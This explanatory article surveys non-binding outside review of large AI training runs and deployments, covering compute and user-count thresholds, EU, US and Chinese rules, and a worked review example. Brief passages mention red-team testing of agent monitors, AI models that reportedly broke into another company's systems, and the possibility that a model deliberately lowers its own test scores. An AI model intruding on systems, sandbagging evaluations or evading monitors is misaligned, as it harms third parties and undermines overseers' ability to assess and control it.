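# Non-binding review of large AI training runs and deployments

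## What is non-binding review above a threshold?

Non-binding review above a threshold is a form of oversight in which outside reviewers examine artificial intelligence projects that pass a set size and report their findings and recommended changes in writing. The developer then decides whether to go ahead. The project may be training a model or releasing it, and its size may be measured by computing power or number of users. Existing versions differ widely on whether developers must submit to the review and, separately, on whether they must follow its recommendations.

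### Training runs and deployments

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using data or trial and error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. The largest runs take months and use much of a company's computing power. Companies therefore plan them well ahead, which makes it possible to review them before they start.

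A company deploys a model when it makes the model available for real use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count use by the company's own staff as deployment too. This is usually called internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. An internal system may be able to do things a public chatbot can't, such as run code on the company's servers, and companies often use internal versions that comply with any request. Internal systems may also be in use long before outsiders hear of them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), so a review that waits for public release could start half a year late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies test internal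 systems less thoroughly than released ones, but calls this speculative because outsiders see so little.

### The parts of a review

A review has six elements: a trigger, a submission, a reviewer, a time allowed, an output and a duty to respond.

The trigger is the measurable condition that brings a project under review, such as training compute, users, revenue or a test score. Compute is popular because a developer can forecast it before the run begins. It is a poor measure of danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend it only as a first filter to select models for a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes a similar position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that compute doesn't capture how a company distributes a model or how widely people adopt it, which is one argument for counting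 users as well.

A trigger can also be an event. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which studies reviews by outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices with employee-like access, suggests a jump in capability, a change in what AI agents have permission to do, or a serious incident. Often only the developer can see that such an event has happened, so the review depends on the developer to report it. Developers also need to know where the threshold is. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) offers export controls as a model. For decades, those rules set public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, that let companies work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

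Submission covers whether the developer has to come forward and what it provides, which might be documents, a model to test, or access to staff and internal systems. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see whatever the company's own risk assessors see, and they want developers to give a reason when they refuse a request.

The reviewer could be a government body, a private evaluator or a panel of experts. Charnock and colleagues say that, to be independent, reviewers must at least control the text of their report, disclose their conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on the result. They would not exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the expertise.

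The time allowed for a review may be fixed, open-ended or continuous. In an early trial in March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at the developer Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. In another that summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into another company's systems. They had planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. A fixed period lets both sides plan, but it can easily run out before the reviewers understand what they are looking at.

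The output ranges from a private memo to a detailed public report, and much depends on the terms of the agreement. An agreement may contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, in which case the public learns only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues note that the terms of the OpenAI investigation let the company redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

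The last element is whether the developer must respond to the reviewers and, if so, whether privately or publicly.

### Must the developer submit, and must it obey?

These two questions are independent of each other, so there are four combinations.

| | The outcome is advisory | The outcome binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Submission is mandatory** | A proposed duty to file a risk assessment before a training run and hear outside comment on it | Drug approval |
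| **Submission is voluntary** | US pre-release review of AI models since June 2026 | Commercial arbitration |

Belfield imagines a mandatory but advisory review, in which developers might have to submit a structured case that a planned run is acceptably safe, and independent assessors could give feedback on it. Drug approval is both mandatory and binding, since a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) draw on this example in *Frontier AI Regulation* when they consider licences for AI. The American arrangement is voluntary and advisory. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give the government early access to certain models and disclaims any licensing requirement. Arbitration is voluntary, but the award binds those who agree to it.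 An AI developer could bind itself in the same way by signing a contract that forbids release without the reviewers' approval.

The table sorts arrangements by their formal rules, and practice may differ. De Mooy thinks American developers probably go along with the government because resisting would be worse for them than complying. If she is right, the arrangement has moved towards de facto licensing, meaning a nominally voluntary or advisory process that developers cannot in practice refuse or disregard.

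An outcome can also fall between purely advisory and binding. Under a comply-or-explain rule, whoever receives advice must either follow it or explain why not. Charnock and colleagues recommend a version of this in which the developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for doing so, and explains why it rejects any important one. The developer can still refuse, but it must do so publicly, so others can criticize its reasons.

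A standstill period is a fixed time during which a project may not proceed while reviewers work. If the reviewers have no veto, the project may start when the period ends, even if all of them advised against it. The pause is meant to give the developer their findings while it can still change its plans easily. The delay may be a considerable burden for a company whose data centre is ready to use.

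Advice can also go to a regulator with binding powers. Belfield describes a later stage of regulation in which independent bodies test a finished model and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to authorise its release or first require more tests or stronger safeguards. The testers only advise, but a bad result could stop the developer from releasing the model, so this arrangement is much closer to licensing than the word "advice" suggests.

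### Reporting, audit and licensing

Reporting means that a developer files information, but nobody has to assess it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, worked this way above a compute threshold. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require extensive reporting from developers (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Newer state laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Filing can lead to review, but review begins only when someone has the job of reading the file and judging what it contains.

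Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the standards that apply to it. The Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, in addition to its reporting duties. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing depends on a meaningful set of safety and security standards. A reviewer can answer a looser question before anyone has written a standard, such as whether a training run is sensible given what people know today. This makes review suitable for a young technology, but it also leaves the developer more room to dispute the answer.

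Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. It is common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, as Anderljung and colleagues observe. Most licences govern sale or operation, but some apply earlier. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, which is probably the nearest parallel to a licence for a training run. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

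One regime can develop into another, as in Belfield's sketch, where developers first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need a regulator's approval. Supporters of advisory review may therefore see the risk assessment as a good place to stop, while opponents may see it as the last step before licensing.

### One developer, from notification to reply

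Suppose a country adopts mandatory advisory review with a standstill and a comply-or-explain rule. The company, law and numbers in this example are invented, but several of the rules resemble proposals by Belfield and by Charnock and colleagues.

1. Larkfield, an AI developer, forecasts that its next training run will pass the compute line, and it notifies the national Review Office. If the law stopped here, it would be a reporting law.
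2. Larkfield submits its file. The main document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. It covers what the company expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the model from theft, and when it will test it. The Office confirms that the file is complete, and a 60-day standstill begins.
3. The Office appoints four reviewers, who declare their conflicts of interest. They read the file, interview engineers and test Larkfield's previous model. They also ask for the company's full research plan. Larkfield refuses, on the ground that most of the plan has nothing to do with this run, and the reviewers record the refusal.
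4. On day 35 the reviewers send Larkfield a draft. The company has ten days to correct errors of fact and to request redactions of security-sensitive detail. It cannot strike out a finding because the finding is unfavourable.
5. On day 45 the Office publishes the report, with three recommendations. Larkfield should cut the number of staff who can copy the model, test partly trained versions for hacking ability at set points in the run, and put off the start by two months so that it can first check the software that monitors its AI agents.
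6. On day 58 Larkfield publishes its reply. It accepts the first two recommendations and gives dates. It declines the delay and says that it will check the monitoring software while the run is under way.
7. The standstill expires at the end of day 60, and Larkfield starts the run the next morning. The reviewers still think this is a mistake. They have no power to stop it.

Larkfield would have broken the law if it had failed to notify, started early or published no reply, but it was free to reject a recommendation. If Larkfield could skip step 1 without penalty, submission would be voluntary. If the Office could prolong the standstill until it was satisfied, it would hold a veto, and the review would in effect be a licence. After the run, deploying the finished model may trigger a second review with the same steps, ideally before Larkfield's own staff have come to rely on the model.

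### The case for the form and the doubt about it

The basic argument for advisory review is that it brings in information and outside scrutiny without giving anyone a veto. Companies judge their own models under commercial pressure, and a close-knit team can persuade itself that its worries are unfounded. Brundage and colleagues report that testing before release by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, identified safety issues that developers then addressed. A veto would be harder for the state to exercise well, because officials would have to know how safe is safe enough. Anderljung and colleagues think government enforcement will be necessary, but they still warn that premature action could lock in bad rules. The basic argument against advisory review is that a developer can ignore the advice. It has most reason to do so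 when following the advice would mean losing a lot of money or its lead over a rival, and those may well be the cases that worried the reviewers.

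## Which training runs does a compute threshold catch?

Advisory review can only help if the right projects reach the reviewers. Most laws that single out large AI models do so by training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while American texts mostly use 10²⁶.

A developer can predict a run's compute before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. Afterwards, an outsider can check the developer's figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing any code or data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out that high thresholds also spare universities and small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computation costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, on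 rather optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices.

Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. A regulator can therefore use compute to predict roughly how capable a model will be, but not which dangerous skills it will have.

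### Estimating the compute

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. For such a model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two steps. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

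Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run passes the European line more than three times over, but gets only about a third of the way to the American one. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens crosses both:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In a 2025 study also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is close in size to the first example. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. Some designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, need an adjustment. These models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those count. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters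 for each token, its run would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross only the European threshold.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieve, typically 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of top speed, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

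Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A gap of that size could put the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run above the American threshold on one method and below it on the other. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, to decide whether a run exceeds the threshold.

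Deciding which computation to count is harder, and two honest developers could report different totals for the same work. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, because scaling laws describe that stage and developers repeat the later ones many times. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state. They would leave out abandoned experiments and reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the preamble names synthetic data.

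Timing also makes it difficult to review a run in advance. Companies plan large runs early, but Erben and colleagues think a developer typically becomes sure that a run will cross the threshold only one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. A 60-day review like Larkfield's would have to start from provisional figures or delay a run that was ready to start.

### The legal lines

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills often combine a high compute threshold inspired by that order with a test of compute cost or revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest a law that would apply to companies based on their spending, regardless of the size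 of their models.

| Text | Compute line | Revenue or spending test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None attached to this line | In force; duties for these models since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| California S.B. 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training compute worth at least $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
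| California S.B. 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fuller duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposal of July 2025 |

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, and Illinois's S.B. 315, which was approved in 2026, share many features with California's law. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at an earlier stage in June 2026.

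A model above the European threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Its developer may argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that met both its compute and cost tests. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the second example run would cost about $84 million, so the bill would not have covered it even though it crossed the compute threshold. A fixed dollar threshold also exempts larger runs as chips get cheaper. Under S.B. 53, by contrast, the compute threshold determines which models count as frontier models, and the revenue test determines which of their developers have the fuller duties.

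Developers seldom publish their training compute, so counts of models above a threshold rely heavily on estimates. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ as of July 2024. Among models available in the EU, they found one officially reported above 10²⁵, Inflection-2, and estimates that put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above it. They placed the frontier at the time between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued for two years, the largest runs of mid-2026 would fall between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷, above every compute threshold in the table, though this is only an extrapolation. Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that a 10²⁵ threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

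### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the compute threshold, but only as a first filter. Training compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. Notification, testing and risk assessment would follow, and the results should determine which safeguards apply. They would allow compute alone to trigger a few precautions, such as strong cybersecurity, as long as the developer may drop any that prove unnecessary. This approach suits advisory review quite well, because reviewing a harmless model takes some staff time and perhaps causes a delay, but doesn't impose permanent safeguards on the developer.

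Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor basis for such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents much of her case to policymakers. The arguments deserve an answer on their merits, even though Cohere has a commercial interest in these rules.

Compute doesn't determine capability. Better data, new designs and improvements after training can all raise performance without a matching rise in compute, and smaller models often beat larger ones. Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because it measures size by parameters rather than compute. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 80 billion parameters on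 1.5 trillion tokens. Cohere is still right that two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in capability.

Cohere also argues that capability doesn't determine risk. It compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage may power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive is less worrying than a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Cohere fears that a focus on very large models will draw safety staff away from harms that smaller ones already cause, such as bias and misinformation.

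Heim and Koessler reply that other rules should deal with those harms, and that most AI regulation shouldn't depend on compute. That works for a biased hiring tool, which a regulator can govern through employment rules whatever its size, but less well for a small specialised model with dangerous biological skills. Executive Order 14110 tried to catch such models with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations. Heim and Koessler are unsure about that approach because the evidence for scaling laws in biology is limited. Specialised biological tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many developers.

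The most serious problem with a compute threshold is that a dangerous model can fall below it and go untested. Catching a harmless model by mistake is less serious because later tests can clear it. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if someone brings the right model to its attention.

### What has weakened the proxy

When governments first wrote these thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of a language model's training compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, has since taken a larger share. Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave an industry range of 10% to 20% in 2025 and reported that many observers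 expected the share to grow.

Post-training can also greatly improve a model with little computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the gain can match that of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those estimates, the 3.6 × 10²⁵ run could produce a model as capable as one that took at least 1.8 × 10²⁶ without post-training improvements, but its official compute total would barely rise.

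The rules for counting computation in reinforcement learning can greatly change a training run's total. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, roughly 500 times less. A total that covered only the learning would miss nearly all of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the system that produced them.

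Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs when someone uses it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside S.B. 1047's definition. With models like these, a developer or customer can get stronger performance after training by paying for more computation per question.

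Each year, as algorithms improve, it takes less compute to train a model to a given level of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

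Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, adds to the problem. Erben and colleagues would count the computation that the first model, or teacher, performs while helping to train the second. They would exclude the teacher's own training, because nobody knows how to calculate what share of it to attribute to the new model. The official total therefore omits some of the computation behind the new model's ability. A product may also combine dozens or hundreds of small models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than a single large model.

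These problems are very damaging if the threshold is meant to catch every model with a given ability. They matter less for the more modest aim that Erben and colleagues recommend, which is to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. Companies have tended to use their efficiency gains for bigger runs, so the leading models should mostly stay near the top of the compute ranking even as the abilities reachable with a fixed amount of compute change. However, a model that matches last year's leaders on far less compute gets no review. It may be as dangerous as they were, unless reviewers have since learned that such models are manageable or society has built better defences.

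### Capability tests and company triggers

A test of what a model can do is closer to what reviewers care about. The American pre-release review uses such a test, a classified benchmark of cyber capability. But a test can't trigger a review before the model is trained, and Heim and Koessler considered capability forecasts still too unreliable to do so. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also difficult, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a developer, or possibly the model itself, may deliberately lower the score.

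Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. Independent testers would reduce this problem, but they would need early access to every plausible candidate. Someone would first have to list those candidates using a simpler measure, and compute is the obvious one.

Effective compute is a compromise between the two. It adjusts the raw total for efficiency, so a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of a reference model would count as 8 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to use for the comparison, and the calculation may require a company to reveal how its algorithms have improved.

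Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with progress automatically, but if the best scores hardly moved for a year, it would oddly cover only systems close to the very top. They accept that cruder measures such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

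Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a company's spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. This group changes much more slowly than the models do, and lawmakers without technical training can follow its spending more easily than new training methods. A company trigger also avoids most arguments about which computation counts as training.

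Ball and Ramakrishnan also think many of the risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from theft, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmful only when used together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulating products one at a time makes more sense for drugs than for AI models.

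This argument is persuasive for rules about security and internal procedures. But a spending threshold that triggers reviews of training runs could miss a newcomer that does advanced work cheaply. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Accountants could also disagree about what counts as AI research, much as engineers disagree about what counts as training.

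The larger problem is that a spending threshold identifies which companies to review, but not when to review them. A developer that spends more than $1 billion is covered all year and may carry out many runs in that time, most of them small. The law would still need a second trigger, which could be based on compute, to determine which run reviewers should examine.

### Moving the line

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so someone needs the power to change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Executive Order 14110 gave this task to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update the technical conditions regularly. If a statute sets the threshold and doesn't delegate the power to change it, the legislature has to amend the statute.

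It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same ability takes less compute each year. But there may be reason to raise it if models that once looked alarming prove manageable. The AI Act also mentions hardware efficiency as a reason to change the threshold, which Heim and Koessler think may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but don't make the run any less dangerous, so a regulator that raises the threshold for this reason is reducing its workload and accepting more risk.

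Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exclude the first example run but still cover the second. They also want the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year with technical experts. They discuss another option, a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known run. If that run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A developer's duties would then depend on the size of its rivals' runs, which they may not have disclosed, so the regulator would have to publish the current threshold well before companies settled their plans.

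The regulator also has to consider how many reviews its staff can carry out. Lowering the threshold tenfold to keep pace with better algorithms might be right on safety grounds but leave staff with more reviews than they could do properly.

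## Which deployments does a user-count threshold catch?

A company can train a model with little compute and still put it on tens of millions of phones. A compute threshold would not flag such a model for review, but a user-count threshold would. The best-known user-count threshold is in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. China sets much lower user thresholds for AI companions.

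### Exposure and dependence

The number of users mainly measures how many people a fault in the product can reach. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If 10,000 people each have ten conversations a month with it, this happens about once a month, and with 50 million equally active users it happens about 5,000 times a month. The model is the same in both cases, and a test of a few thousand conversations before release would probably have missed the fault.

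User numbers are also a rough sign of dependence. People who rely on a product for work or companionship lose something when the developer changes or withdraws it. A reviewer who recommends withdrawing a product with 50 million users is therefore asking for much more than one who recommends delaying a launch, and the developer has more reason to refuse. But the user count is a poor measure of how much each person depends on the product, because someone who talks to an AI companion for three hours every night counts the same as someone who asks it a single question.

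The count also doesn't measure what the model can do. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even with twenty users if one of them wants to build one. An internal model has no users outside the company, however capable it is. And when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't count the users, because people run their own copies without telling it.

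A user-count threshold also can't trigger a review of a product's first release unless it relies on a forecast, because users arrive after launch. It can still trigger a review before the developer adds an important feature to a product that is already popular.

### Who counts as a user?

A service's user count depends heavily on how "user" is defined. Registered accounts accumulate over the years and include people who left long ago, while the number of monthly active users rises and falls. A service with 2 million accounts and 80,000 monthly active users would look large if measured by accounts and small if measured by active users.

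The DSA uses the average number of monthly "active recipients" over six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which is non-binding staff guidance, interprets this term broadly for platforms. Someone who scrolls through a marketplace's listings counts even without an account or a purchase, as do traders and advertisers. A search engine's users count only if they submit a query and see results. Companies should avoid counting a person twice for using both a phone and a laptop, but the guidance does not authorize them to track people to do this. They may leave out bots if they have the technical means to identify them. Two careful companies could easily reach different totals for similar services.

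Whether a service passes the threshold can depend on how its users are counted. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and other sellers' goods on the same pages. It reported about 83 million monthly users in all, nearly twice the threshold. It attributed only about 31 million of them, well below the threshold, to the marketplace, which is the part that the DSA covers. Under the Commission's guidance, everyone who visits such a mixed page counts, since they all see other sellers' listings. The EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation in September 2025.

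AI makes the problem harder because one model can run inside many companies' products. Suppose ten apps, each with 20 million users in the EU, all use the same model. None of the apps would meet a 45 million user threshold for services, yet the model could reach 200 million people, or fewer if the apps share users. A threshold that counts a model's users across all apps would catch this, but only if the developer could find out how many users each app has, and the app companies may not want to tell a supplier that.

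### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The Act treats reach as a source of risk in itself. The European Commission's *the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review the Act required, found the threshold well suited to its purpose. The Commission was judging its own work, though it left open whether generative AI would require a rethink by November 2027.

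Services publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission then designates those above the threshold, sometimes within months. The retailer Shein opened its EU marketplace to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users the following February. The Commission designated it two months later.

ChatGPT took longer to designate. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an average of 120.4 million people a month in the EU used its search feature, more than two and a half times the Digital Services Act's threshold. As Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains, the legal question was whether a service that writes its own answers, where a conventional search engine returns links, is a search engine under the Act. The European Commission decided that it is, and designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates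 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes it as the first AI chatbot to receive this status. The new duties apply by January 2027, about fifteen months after the disclosure. The user numbers were already clear in October 2025, so the legal question probably caused most of the wait before designation.

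It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. When the decision was made, OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience, because the chatbot can hold a conversation without searching the web. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to the search engine. The Commission also seems to want to be able to look beyond search. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that it will have powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, where applicable.

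Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (FRA, 2022) requires a designated service to assess the risks that its design and use create for society, such as harm to children, elections or mental health. The service must do this at least once a year and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then reduce the risks it has found. It must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the service has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify not doing so and describe any alternative measures. It later publishes the audit report and its reply, with confidential material removed.

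Submission is therefore mandatory, and a service must comply with the auditor's advice or explain why it hasn't. The Commission, however, has binding powers. It can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and it may well use a bad audit as evidence. A service must assess a risky new function before launch, but there is no standstill period, so it needn't wait for anyone to read the assessment.

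### Ten thousand business users

The EU AI Act also considers user numbers, but gives them a much weaker role. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. One is the model's reach in the EU market. In the text published by AI Act Documents, the Act presumes that this reach has a high impact once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure.

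A developer therefore takes on no new duty on the day it signs up its ten-thousandth business customer. The presumption covers only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others, including the model's benchmark performance and level of autonomy.

Counting businesses partly covers people who use a model through another firm's product, but it ignores how many customers each business has. The presumption would apply to a model that reaches 500,000 people through 10,000 small firms with 50 customers each, but not to one that reaches as many as 90 million people through nine banks with 10 million customers each. A count of "registered" businesses can also include firms that opened an account and never used it.

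Annex XIII has no place of its own on the two axes because it contains no review. It helps determine which developers must meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, and the Commission can enforce those duties.

### China's rules for AI companions

China already required security assessments of some online services, but it did not use a user count to decide which ones. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI law from the firm Han Kun, describes the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require an assessment when a service has the character of a public-opinion outlet or the capacity to mobilise society. This wording gives officials a lot of discretion and makes it hard for a company to tell whether it is covered.

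The newer rules use numbers. They have applied since 15 July 2026 to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, lists what obliges a provider to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator:

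- the launch of a service, or of new companion features in an existing one
- a major change in the service caused by new technology
- 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest

The authorities can add other circumstances, and they can also simply tell a provider to do an assessment.

Meeting either user threshold is enough, so the service with 2 million accounts and 80,000 active users would be covered. Both are very low for a country of about 1.4 billion people. A service reaches the monthly threshold when one person in 14,000 uses it, compared with roughly one in ten under the DSA. The thresholds also have a different function from the DSA's. Every new service needs an assessment at launch, and reaching a user threshold triggers a second check, when the provider has real users to study. This is sensible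 because nobody can observe at launch whether people will become dependent on an AI companion.

The provider does the assessment itself and must cover training data, protections for children and the elderly, complaints, and how the service recognises and responds to a user in crisis. It must also report users' ages and how long they use the service, which partly measures the dependence that a user count misses. The provincial regulator reviews the reports in writing every year, and it can inspect the provider on site or order a new assessment if the provider hasn't done one properly. App stores must check whether a companion app has met the assessment and filing rules and act if it hasn't, for example by refusing to list it.

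Submission is mandatory, but the text doesn't require the regulator to approve a report before launch, so on paper this is closer to filing than to licensing. However, the authorities can summon a provider's managers and require changes when they find a significant risk. They can also order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. This power matters far more than the fines. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the ordinary maximum fine at about $15,000, or $30,000 if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

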